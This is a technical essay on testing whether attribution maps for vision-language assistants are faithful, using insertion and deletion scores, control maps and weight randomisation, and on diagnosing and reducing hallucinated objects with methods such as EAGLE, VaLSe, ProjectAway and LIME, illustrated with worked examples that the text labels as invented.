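Some calculations hide such dips. *Tracing the Evidence* forces each curve to move in one direction. On a deletion curve, it replaces every value with the lowest value so far. A curve of 1.0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 becomes 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the area under it falls from 0.525 to 0.45. The correction can only improve a method's score, and it helps most when the curve is erratic. Anyone who uses it should also plot the original curve.

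*Tracing the Evidence* uses blur, the gentler filling, and re-encodes the altered image at every step. The assistant may still react to the blur itself, so a control map with the same amount of blur is necessary.

Another approach is to retrain the model on altered pictures, so that such pictures are familiar to it. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), a study of small medical-image classifiers, mentions these "remove-and-retrain" tests. Retraining an assistant with billions of parameters for every map would be impractical, and the result would describe the retrained assistant, not the original.

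### What chance looks like

An area of 0.5 is not the chance level. If a random half of the patches is enough to recognise a cake, for example, a random ranking would have an insertion score well above 0.5.

Subtracting a map's deletion score from its insertion score corrects for this. Deleting the regions that a map ranks highest leaves the same picture as restoring the regions that it ranks lowest, as long as both tests use the same filling. A map's deletion score is therefore the insertion score of the same map with its ranking reversed. A random ranking is still random when reversed, so its two scores are equal on average. The difference is then about 0 for a map without information and negative for a map that ranks the most important regions lowest.

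Forcing the curves to move in one direction breaks this rule because it raises insertion scores and lowers deletion scores. In *Tracing the Evidence*, the perturbation method ReAGent had an insertion score of 0.505 and a deletion score of 0.458 on MMStar. The paper compares VTRACE with seven methods, but none is a random ranking, so it is unclear how much of ReAGent's 0.047 difference would arise by chance.

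The difference helps compare two reports on the same method. Xing and colleagues tested their optimised mask with LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMVP, and Chen and colleagues ran it again on the same benchmark.

| Method and test | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask, original report | 0.811 | 0.366 | 0.445 |
| Optimised mask, rerun, all words | 0.7717 | 0.7698 | 0.0019 |
| Optimised mask, rerun, sensitive words | 0.5825 | 0.5781 | 0.0044 |
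| EAGLE, all words | 0.7960 | 0.7474 | 0.0486 |
| EAGLE, sensitive words | 0.6867 | 0.5027 | 0.1840 |

In the original report, the mask looks highly informative. In the rerun, it is barely distinguishable from a random ranking.

### Dilution and rescaling

Part of the discrepancy comes from the scales. Xing and colleagues report rescaled scores, while the figures in the rerun appear to be plain averages of token probabilities. The two are related by

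$$\text{plain area} = b + (o - b) \times \text{rescaled area},$$

where $o$ is the target score with the original image and $b$ is the target score with the baseline. Words that don't need the image have nearly the same $o$ and $b$, and averaging over them shrinks every difference between methods. In the cake sentence, blurring lowers the probabilities of the three object words by 1.14 in total. If the other nine words do not change, the average fall over the twelve is 0.095, and a rescaled difference of 0.445 between insertion and deletion shrinks to 0.04.

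This dilution cannot explain the whole discrepancy, because the difference is almost as small for the sensitive words. If masking the image lowers their scores by more than the cut-off of 0.2, a rescaled difference of 0.445 should correspond to a plain difference of at least about 0.09. That is about 20 times the 0.0044 found in the rerun.

The rerun's masks were therefore probably worse than the original ones. Xing and colleagues used only image-dependent questions and selected words, and their search may fail without a clear gap between the original and blurred scores. Chen and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to its parameters. The fillings may also have differed. Changing these factors one at a time would show which of them matter. Until then, quoting either pair of scores without the other would be misleading.

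Rescaling amplifies noise when $o$ and $b$ are close. "Fork" has a probability of 0.62 with the photograph and 0.55 without it, so a random change of 0.02 becomes 0.02 / 0.07, or about 0.29, on the rescaled curve. That is enough to make a useless map look good, or the reverse. The unscaled range should therefore appear next to every rescaled score.

The score also depends on whether one rescales probabilities or their logarithms. Suppose the probability of "cake" starts at 0.90, falls to 0.30 partway through deletion, and ends at 0.03. At the partway point, the rescaled probability is (0.30 − 0.03) / 0.87 ≈ 0.31, while the rescaled log-probability is ln(0.30/0.03) / ln(0.90/0.03) ≈ 0.68. Gong and colleagues rescale log-likelihoods, which is one reason their removal scores look so high beside those in other papers.

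Even with the same map-making method and the same rescaling, scores are hard to compare across assistants. For optimised masks on MMVP, Xing and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.366 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.474 with Mini-Gemini-7B, which has the same language model but processes images differently. The masks for Mini-Gemini may be worse, or blurring the image may affect its answers less.

### Maps that ignore the assistant

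Simple maps made without the assistant show how high a map can score with no information about the assistant. A random map ranks the patches in random order. A centre map ranks them by their distance from the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to place the subject. An edge map ranks them by local contrast. These are invented results for the word "cake".

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
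|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Centre map | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Edge map | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Random map, average | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

The attribution map is far better than chance but only slightly better than pointing at the middle of the photograph. Cropping the photograph to move the cake towards a corner would show whether the map follows the cake.

A random map is often too easy to beat, because it selects scattered patches, and neighbouring patches can make up for their loss. A fairer control is to shift the attribution map by several rows and columns, wrapping it around at the edges. The shifted copy has the same shapes and distribution of scores, but in the wrong place.

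### The wrong word and the wrong picture

A map for "cake" should predict how removing patches affects the word "cake" better than a map for "plate" does. The test is to rank the patches by each map, remove them in that order, and measure the effect on both words. If the two maps do equally well on both words, they show what is important in the photograph generally, and calling one of them the map for "cake" is misleading.

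The placebo test by Li and colleagues, in which TAM's overlap fell to 6.2 per cent, is a version of this control for outlines. Raw attention overlaps the correct object by not much more than this, 8.2 per cent, and attention rollout by less, 5.74 per cent. This doesn't prove that those maps ignore the word, because small maps have a low overlap with any object. Each method's result should be judged against its own wrong-word score.

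Comparing the maps of two words at different positions in the answer tests whether the map changes with position. To test whether it changes with the word, one can compare the maps of two candidates for the same position, such as "fork" and "spoon". An attention map cannot pass this second test because it is the same for both candidates.

Using the wrong picture controls for patterns that depend only on position. One keeps the question and the answer, replaces the cake photograph with an unrelated one of the same dimensions, such as a photograph of a street, and makes a new map for "cake". If the new map resembles the first, much of the pattern comes from the layout of the sequence or from positions that score highly whatever the image shows. A single street photograph might happen to have something bright in the same place, so averaging the maps from several unrelated pictures is better.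 If this average ranks the patches of the cake photograph nearly as well as the real map does, the real map contains little information about that photograph.

### Scrambled weights

A faithful map depends on what the assistant learned, so randomising the learned weights should change it. Angelakis cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that visually plausible maps can persist after randomisation. A map that does not change may still outline the objects in the picture, but it cannot explain what the model learned.

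A vision-language assistant has three parts that are worth randomising separately, starting each time from the intact assistant. Shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix keeps their overall size but destroys the learned arrangement. The answer being traced stays the same throughout.

Shuffling the language model's weights, including the unembedding matrix, should remove any connection between the map and the word "cake". If the slice of cake still stands out in the map, its outline comes from the encoder's features. If the bright patches gather at one end of the visual tokens, they probably reflect the order of the tokens.

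Shuffling the connector gives the language model vectors it never learned to use. Some structure in the map may legitimately survive, because patches that were similar before the connector usually remain similar after it. The map can still separate the slice from the table, but the maps for "cake" and "plate" should no longer differ meaningfully.

Shuffling the encoder's weights leaves the visual tokens with little more than position, colour and simple local patterns. If a map still follows the rim of the plate after this, it is behaving like an edge detector.

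A faithful method must pass these tests, but passing them proves little. A method that produced new random noise after every change to the weights would also pass, so the removal tests are needed too. It helps to run the method twice on the unchanged assistant first, because if those two maps differ, comparing maps from before and after a change to the weights is meaningless.

### Why cosine similarity can hide a failure

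The randomisation tests need a measure of how much two maps differ. Cosine similarity is a common choice, but it can be close to 1 even when the maps highlight entirely different places.

Two maps can have a cosine similarity close to 1 even when they highlight different patches. For example, two maps of 196 patches might each have 20 patches that score 1.2, with none in common, and score 1 everywhere else. The sum of the products is 204 and the squared length of each map is 204.8, so the cosine is 204 / 204.8 ≈ 0.996. It is high because all the values are positive and the background dominates both sums. If a program rescales the maps before drawing them, the background turns black and the reader sees two unrelated pictures.

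Subtracting each map's mean before computing the cosine gives the Pearson correlation, which is −0.11 in this example. Rank correlation also ignores the background level that the maps share. The overlap between the brightest tenth of patches in each map directly measures what a reader would notice.

Angelakis's results show how differently these measures can respond. He compared 3,600 maps from classifiers with maps from compressed copies of the same classifiers. On average, the cosine similarity was 0.999955, the rank correlation was 0.9944, and the overlap of the top 10 per cent of patches was 0.9692. The copies were supposed to match, so all three results are favourable, but the cosine barely registered the differences that the other two measures detected. In a randomisation test, where the maps are supposed to differ, a high cosine could make a sound method look as if it had failed. A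 drop in cosine from 0.999 to 0.95 could also be mistaken for stability even if most of the bright patches had moved.

### A minimum protocol

The following tests are enough for one map of one word, assuming access to the answer's probabilities.

1. Record the target, the preceding words and the target score with the original and the baseline image. If the two scores are almost equal, skip the rescaled curves and report the effect of covering individual regions instead.
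2. Compute insertion and deletion with the answer fixed, in 20 steps, using the same filling for both. Report the two scores, their difference and the unforced curves.
3. Do the same for 19 shifted copies of the map. If position made no difference, the real map would have the largest difference of the 20 only one time in 20.
4. Do the same for a centre map, an edge map, a map for another word in the answer and a map for the same word from another picture. The real map should beat all four.
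5. Repeat the comparison with a second filling, especially if the method optimised its map with the first. A lead that disappears was probably a reaction to the filling.
6. Once for each combination of method and assistant, shuffle the language model, the connector and the encoder separately on a few dozen pictures. Compare the maps by rank correlation and by the overlap of their brightest patches.

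Steps 2 to 4 use 24 rankings. Each ranking needs 38 altered pictures, and all of them share the original and the baseline, so the total is 914 forward passes. These take about 46 seconds at 20 passes a second. Repeating them with the second filling doubles the time. If the named object is in the picture, overlap with its outline can also be reported, under plausibility.

To compare two methods, one should run both on the same pictures with the same target words and analyse the difference for each picture. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 105 questions has a standard error of about 0.02, so a lead of less than 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

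## Diagnosing hallucinated objects

A map of "fork" that passes these tests ranks the regions correctly, but it does not show whether any of them mattered much. Programs usually stretch the scores before drawing them, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\hat m_j = \frac{m_j - \min_k m_k}{\max_k m_k - \min_k m_k}.$$

Suppose covering three regions in turn lowers the probability of "cake" by 0.60, 0.20 and 0, and the probability of "fork" by 0.03, 0.01 and 0. Both maps become 1, 0.33 and 0 when rescaled to a maximum of 1. This rescaling gives any map that isn't completely flat a bright spot, even if the word came almost entirely from the text.

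TAM partly avoids the problem. Li and colleagues rescale the scores of the visual and text tokens together, so the image can stay dim when a word has the highest score. But a dim logit-lens map does not prove that the image had little effect.

Searching for the location behind an answer only makes sense once the photograph's total effect on that answer is known. It is safer to measure this total directly, by blurring the whole photograph and scoring the fixed answer again, than to add up the unscaled scores of a gradient map. In *Seeing It or Not?*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed EAGLE) defend a sum of this kind for VaLSe, a method that builds on Chefer's rule. They argue that the products of attention weights and gradients add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output for pure noise. The argument assumes that noise reduces all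 the attention weights to zero, which cannot happen because each row of weights adds up to 1. Chefer's rule also discards the negative products.

### How often the image hardly matters

Xing and colleagues measured this total for three assistants on three sets of questions meant to require the image. The table gives the percentage of answers whose probability fell by less than 30 per cent when the researchers blurred the image completely.

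| Assistant | CV-Bench | MMStar | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 25.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 13.6 | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| Cambrian | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The 25.3 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 is about 76 of MMVP's 300 questions. The probability fell by between 30 and 70 per cent on another 16.3 per cent of the questions, and by more than 70 per cent on the remaining 58.4 per cent.

These figures probably understate how many words depend little on the image, because small changes multiply over the tokens of an answer. If blurring the image lowers the probability of each of ten tokens by 3.5 per cent, the answer's probability falls by 30 per cent, although no single word depended much on the image. An assistant that writes longer answers could therefore seem to rely more on the image, which may explain some of the gap between Cambrian and the other two.

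A small fall does not make an answer wrong either, because a guess from the text is often correct. The VaLSe paper describes an assistant that correctly says an image contains two clocks, although the map for "two" misses the relevant evidence. The paper concludes that the assistant guessed. Blurring the clocks could test this.

### Four sources of a hallucinated word

Diagnosis starts with checking whether the object is really absent. CHAIR, a common measure of hallucination, compares the objects named in a caption with the annotations of the photograph. Chen, Zheng and colleagues show a case in which CHAIR flagged a word as hallucinated, although they found the object in the picture by following the map. Annotators miss things, so when a map highlights a small, clear region, it is worth enlarging that region to look for the object.

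If the photograph contains no fork, the word "fork" could have come from several sources. The language prior may have supplied it, or an associated object, such as the plate, may have acted as a cue. The assistant may have misread a region, for example by taking a glint on the rim for the tines of a fork. The scene as a whole may also have suggested a laid table, without any one region being decisive. Each source should produce a different pattern of results when one blurs the whole photograph, blurs a single region, or changes the words before "fork".

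| Source of "fork" | Whole photograph blurred | One region blurred | Preceding words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language prior | Small fall | Small fall, wherever the blur is | Large fall |
| Associated object | Large fall | Large fall if the blur covers the plate | Small fall while the plate is visible |
| Misread region | Large fall | Large fall even if the blur covers only the glint | Small fall |
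| Overall scene | Large fall if the blur hides the scene | Small fall, wherever the blur is | Small fall |

To change the words, one can replace "a slice of cake on a white plate next to a" with "an object next to a", keep the photograph, and score "fork" again. "Fork" must still make sense after the new words. Each replacement also changes which other objects are likely, so it is better to average over several than to use one.

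Blurring the image can mislead when the scene is what prompts the hallucinated object. A light blur keeps the colours and layout, so a laid table can still look like one. The probability of "fork" then stays high, and the word seems to come from the text. Replacing the image with a few unrelated photographs, such as street scenes, avoids this mistake.

Either of two sources can also be enough to produce a word by itself. Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.62 normally, 0.55 with the photograph blurred, 0.50 with neutral words, and 0.04 with both changes. Testing each change separately makes both sources look unimportant, so one has to test the changes together, as with the two slices of cake.

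A map alone cannot separate these sources, though researchers sometimes use one that way. In an example from Li and colleagues, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to a question about a desert. The map highlighted the desert and the word "year" in the question, and they infer that the assistant recognised both but could not connect them. That is plausible, but the highlighting on the desert shows only that the word "desert" can be decoded from that region. Asking the assistant separately what the picture shows would test recognition more directly.

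### Two assistants and one missing fork

Two assistants each write "fork" with a probability of 0.62 for the cake photograph. The other probabilities below, also invented, show that the assistants do so for different reasons.

| What the assistant receives | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph and words | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Whole photograph blurred | 0.55 | 0.10 |
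| Only the plate blurred | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| An equal area of table blurred | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Only the glint on the rim covered | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neutral words before "fork" | 0.06 | 0.48 |

For the first assistant, blurring the whole image lowers the probability of "fork" by only 0.07, a log-likelihood ratio of 0.12. Replacing the text with neutral words lowers it by 0.56. "Fork" therefore came mostly from the language prior, and an attribution map for it would spread a total of only 0.07 over the whole image.

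For the second assistant, blurring everything removes 0.52, a ratio of 1.82. Blurring only the plate removes 0.47, or 90 per cent of that, while blurring an equal area of table makes almost no difference. Covering the glint on the plate also changes little, so the assistant was responding to the plate itself and did not mistake the glint for a fork.

A comparison with "spoon" can support this conclusion. A plate suggests cutlery in general, so blurring it should make "fork" and "spoon" less likely by similar factors. If the assistant had misread a fork-shaped glint, covering the glint should have lowered the probability of "fork" more than that of "spoon".

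The plate may also have influenced the first assistant, but at an earlier word. The word "plate" presumably came from the photograph, and fixed-answer scoring counts that word's effect on later words as the influence of text. To check, one can blur the plate and let the assistant write several new captions. If "plate" and "fork" disappear together, the photograph led to "fork" through the word "plate", even though it had little direct effect on "fork".

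The diagnosis takes little compute. The six rows take six forward passes per assistant, and a more careful version with five control areas, three unrelated photographs and three sets of neutral words takes 15.

### When the two ends hide the middle

The blur test compares only a sharp and a blurred photograph, so it can miss a rise and fall in between. Chen and colleagues object to the log-likelihood ratio for this reason.

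Their alternative uses the whole curve. EAGLE's search has already ranked the regions, so one can restore them in that order and record the word's probability after each step. If $p_t(r)$ is the probability of answer token $t$ with the first $r$ of $N$ regions visible, the influence score is

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \Big( p_t(r) - \min_{1 \le j \le N} p_t(j) \Big).$$

A larger score is supposed to mean that the word depended more on the image. Here is an invented example with four regions, where "fork" has the same two end values as it did for the first assistant.

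| Regions visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cake" | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "fork" | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

For "fork", the minimum over steps 1 to 4 is 0.62, and the score is 0.18 + 0.13 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.37. The score reflects the rise to 0.80, which a comparison of 0.55 with 0.62 would miss.

But "cake" scores only 0.02, although it depends on the image far more. The minimum starts at the first restored region, which is already enough to produce the word, so the sum misses the jump from 0.03 to 0.89. Including the blank image in the minimum fixes this, giving scores of 3.46 for "cake" and 0.65 for "fork". With 64 small regions, the first is rarely enough by itself, so leaving out the blank image does less harm in practice, but including it has no downside.

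The paper's step-by-step algorithm gives a second version of the score, which adds up how far each probability is below the maximum instead of how far it is above the minimum. The two versions can rank the same two words in opposite orders. A word with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 scores 2.55 with the formula and 0.85 with the algorithm, while a word with 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 scores 0.85 with the formula and 2.55 with the algorithm. Anyone who reports an influence score should state which version they used.

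Either version grows with the number of regions, so dividing by $N$ makes scores from different pictures easier to compare. The order of the regions also biases the score. EAGLE chooses it to make the target probable, so even random fluctuations would produce a positive score. Computing the score for a few random orders as well gives an idea of how large it can get by chance.

### Correcting known errors on RePOPE

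Chen and colleagues then used EAGLE to find the regions behind the assistant's wrong answers on RePOPE, both false "Yes" and false "No". Each map explains the correct answer, so the regions that support it least are the natural candidates for the cause of the error. The researchers removed regions step by step until the assistant's written answer was correct.

The table shows the percentage of errors they corrected by removing at most a tenth of the regions, and the average share of regions they had to remove. The figures in brackets are for the best competing method on each measure, either LLaVA-CAM or the optimised mask (iGOS++).

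| Assistant | Errors corrected within a tenth | Average share removed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.5% (37.5%) | 8.4% (47.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.4% (42.2%) | 8.5% (44.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% (35.4%) | 14.4% (53.6%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 80.0% (38.8%) | 6.8% (40.8%) |

For LLaVA-1.5, the 37.5 per cent belongs to the optimised mask, while TAM corrected 18.75 per cent.

Two published cases fit sources in the list above. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a picture that contained a surfboard, and EAGLE traced the answer to the surfboard, which looks like a misread region. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden behind a fork, but found it after the researchers removed the head of the fork from the image. They interpret this as difficulty telling overlapping objects apart. The blanked-out patch at the end of a handle may instead have looked like the bowl of a spoon. Repeating the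 removal with a different filling would help decide between the two explanations.

### Would the same removals break correct answers?

Correcting 77.5 per cent of errors is weaker evidence that EAGLE found their causes than it seems, because the search was designed to produce this outcome. It ranked the regions by how much they raised the probability of the correct answer, and the test then measured whether changing the visible regions in that order produced the correct answer. With 64 regions, there are about 83 million ways to remove up to six. The greedy search tries only a tiny fraction of them, but it selects those that make the correct answer more likely.

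Some errors are also easy to reverse. If an assistant answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.52, almost any disturbance may change the answer to "No". For the correct answers on LLaVA-1.5, the insertion score of TAM, a rival method, exceeded its deletion score by only 0.0002, about what a random ranking would give. Yet removing up to a tenth of the regions, chosen using TAM's map, still corrected 18.75 per cent of the errors. Nearly a fifth of the errors may therefore have been so close to the boundary between "Yes" and "No" that it hardly mattered which regions were removed.

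The evaluation lacks a comparison with answers that were correct from the start. This would mean running the same search on those answers, with a wrong answer as the target, and counting how many flip when at most a tenth of the regions are removed. If 70 per cent flipped, the search could change nearly any answer, and the 77.5 per cent figure would be little evidence about causes. A rate of 5 per cent would show that the wrong answers did depend on a few removable regions. The two groups need similar initial probabilities, because assistants tend to assign lower probabilities to their wrong answers, and low-probability answers flip more easily.

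The rate of broken correct answers also determines whether the method could work as a repair. EAGLE's test requires knowing beforehand that the answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a program tries to flip every answer within the same limit. It would correct about 116 of the 150 errors, but if it also broke more than 13.7 per cent of the 850 correct answers, the assistant would be less accurate than before.

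Two more image edits can test the explanation of a single disputed answer. If the surfboard caused the assistant to answer "snowboard", replacing the surfboard with a bench should remove the error, and pasting it into another beach photograph should reproduce the error. The search did not optimise for either result, so either would be better evidence than the flip itself.

### Detecting hallucinated words from visual tokens

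These tests explain an error that someone has already found. A detector has to find it, without annotations. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, use the logit lens for this purpose. They read the probability of an object's name from every visual token in every layer and keep the highest value:

$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, j} \; p_j^{(\ell)}(o),$$

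where $p_j^{(\ell)}(o)$ is the probability that the lens gives to object $o$ at visual token $j$ in layer $\ell$. They call $c_o$ the assistant's internal confidence that the object is in the picture. If "cake" reaches 0.6 at some patch and "fork" never exceeds 0.02, the detector flags "fork".

On 5,000 COCO photographs, $c_o$ was higher for objects that were present than for objects that were absent, in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. This comparison is easier than detecting hallucinations, because most of the absent objects are things no assistant would have mentioned, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. A detector has to separate real objects from absent ones that the assistant did mention. Jiang and colleagues report that their signal improved mean average precision, a measure of how well a score ranks one group above the other, by 22.45 per cent in one assistant and 47.17 per cent in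 the other.

The signal should work best for hallucinations that come from the language prior. The states of the visual tokens do not depend on the words of the answer, so $c_o$ does not rise when the earlier words make "fork" likely. But if the model misreads a glint as a fork, the patch's state may encode "fork" and raise $c_o$, and the detector would accept the hallucination as a real object.

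Taking a maximum also lets a single odd patch make an object seem present. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the maximum comes from 32 × 576 = 18,432 values. For names with several tokens, Jiang and colleagues use the highest value of any token, so a photograph of a dog could raise the confidence for "hot dog".

Any detector of this kind has to outperform one that uses only the probability the assistant gave the word when writing it. That probability requires no extra computation, and it already separates "cake" at 0.90 from "fork" at 0.62. An attribution signal could seem useful only because it is low whenever the assistant is unsure. A fair test is whether the signal still separates real objects from hallucinated ones among words of similar probability, such as all object words between 0.55 and 0.65. Another is to fit one detector on probability alone and a second on probability and the signal together,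 then compare them on new pictures.

The log-likelihood ratio may not do best in such a test. The results of Shen, Wu and Rajan suggest that a threshold on it would flag many correct words as well as hallucinated ones. The ratio also misses the second assistant's "fork", which scores 1.82 because it depends strongly on the image.

### Editing an object out of the visual tokens

Jiang and colleagues also used the visual tokens to remove hallucinations, with an edit called ProjectAway. It takes the language model's hidden state $t$ for the object's name and subtracts it from the state $k$ of each visual token that points in a similar direction:

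$$k' = k - \alpha \, \frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2} \, t \qquad \text{if } k \cdot t > 0.$$

The assistant then writes a new caption. Applied to one object at a time, the edit removed 86.0 per cent of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 6.9 per cent of the real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3 and 16.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they are more weakly represented in the visual tokens.

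Changing only visual tokens removed 86 per cent of the hallucinations, but the strength of the edit makes it doubtful that all of these came from the image. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit would delete the part of $k$ that points towards "fork". The LLaVA test used $\alpha = 3.5$, which turns a component of 1 into −2.5. The edited tokens therefore point away from "fork", which could suppress the word even if it originally came from the text. Repeating the test with $\alpha = 1$, and with the direction of some unrelated object, would show how much of the effect comes from removing evidence.

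The selective effect is still useful for correcting captions. Editing out all the hallucinated objects known from the annotations reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with at least one hallucinated object from 51.1 to 35.5 per cent, while the number of correctly named objects stayed about the same. Using their own detector instead of the annotations, the researchers report reductions in hallucination of up to 25.7 per cent.

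### Steering with contribution maps

VaLSe uses maps to change the assistant's general behaviour instead of removing particular objects. It selects the words in an answer that have a high log-likelihood ratio, makes a map for each with Chefer's rule, and masks the patches that contributed least. To clean the maps, it makes another for a special token that has no meaning and suppresses the positions that are bright in it, which are probably artefacts. This could erase real evidence if an artefact lies on an object.

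VaLSe then runs the assistant on the original and the masked image with the same answer, and subtracts the hidden features of one run from those of the other. The main direction of these differences over many examples becomes the steering vector for each layer. When the assistant is used later, VaLSe adds these vectors to its hidden features without computing new maps. Chen, Zheng and colleagues report fewer hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5's captions with VaLSe than with any of the other methods they compared.

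The selection of words could work against this purpose. A "fork" like the second assistant's, with a ratio of 1.82, would pass a threshold of 1. VaLSe would then treat the plate as important evidence for "fork" and keep it sharp. The steering suits errors in which the image had too little influence better than errors in which the wrong part of the image had too much.

### Shifting relevance while the assistant writes

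Allouche and Keshet published a method in May 2026 that acts at every step of the answer. They call it LIME, a name it shares with an older and unrelated explanation method. LIME adds small adjustments to the keys and values of the attention layers, and chooses them to raise the relevance of the visual tokens as AttnLRP measures it. The adjustments minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal P} \log \frac{e^{\Phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\Phi_k/\tau}} + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}},$$

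where $\mathcal P$ is the set of visual tokens, $\Phi_i$ is the relevance of token $i$ to the word about to be written, and $k$ runs over all image and text tokens. The first term rewards relevance on the image. The second limits how far the probabilities of the next word can move from their original values. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, LIME takes seven gradient steps for each answer token, and then discards the adjustments before the next one.

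LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer assistant, gained only about one point, from 85.3 to 86.4. Accuracy reflects both false "yes" and false "no" answers, but only a false "yes" names an absent object. If half the questions concern absent objects, we can calculate both error rates from the published accuracy and F1 scores. In the hardest set, which asks about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, most of LLaVA-1.5's gain came from fewer hallucinations. Its rate of false "yes" answers fell from about 25 to 8 per cent, while its rate of correct "yes" answers rose only from 77 to 79 per cent.

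The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent, but LLaVA-1.5 also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, 72 per cent instead of 75.2. MemVR, a method that changes hidden states during generation, had the same share of hallucinated objects among all those mentioned, 13 per cent, but mentioned 80.8 per cent of the real ones. An assistant can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects, so caption length also affects the results. Before VaLSe is applied in its tests, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates in only 20.4 per cent of its captions, compared with 52 here, probably because those captions were shorter.

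Allouche and Keshet tested whether raising the relevance of the image causes the improvement by comparing relevance before and after applying LIME on 100 POPE questions. LIME corrected 23 answers, made 2 right answers wrong, and left 11 wrong and 64 right. The image's share of the relevance rose by 0.121 on average for the corrected answers and by 0.031 for those that stayed wrong. They call the errors hallucinations, but the object was present in all 100 photographs, so each error was a wrong "no". A method that only made the assistant say "yes" more often would also have corrected many of them.

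Their second experiment is more informative, because it changes which tokens LIME favours and keeps everything else the same.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Raised for random tokens | 83.35% |
| Raised for all visual tokens (LIME) | 90.44% |
| Raised only for the object's tokens | 92.12% |
| Lowered for all visual tokens | 82.65% |
| Lowered only for the object's tokens | 79.82% |

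Random tokens made no difference, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the gain. However, raising the relevance of the image added 7.2 points, while lowering it subtracted only 0.59. The reported scores also don't match the description of the experiment, which is supposed to contain only objects that are present. A false "yes" would then be impossible, and an accuracy of 83.24 per cent would imply an F1 score of 90.9. The paper gives 83.12, so the questions may have been more mixed than described.

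LIME's approach suits the first assistant, whose "fork" came from the text. For the second, more relevance on the image could mean more relevance on the plate, which caused the error. Favouring only the object's own tokens does not help with a hallucinated object, because a missing fork has no tokens to favour. A useful evaluation of any such method would first use the blur test to sort the wrong words into those that barely depend on the image and those that depend on it strongly, then report how many the method corrects in each group.
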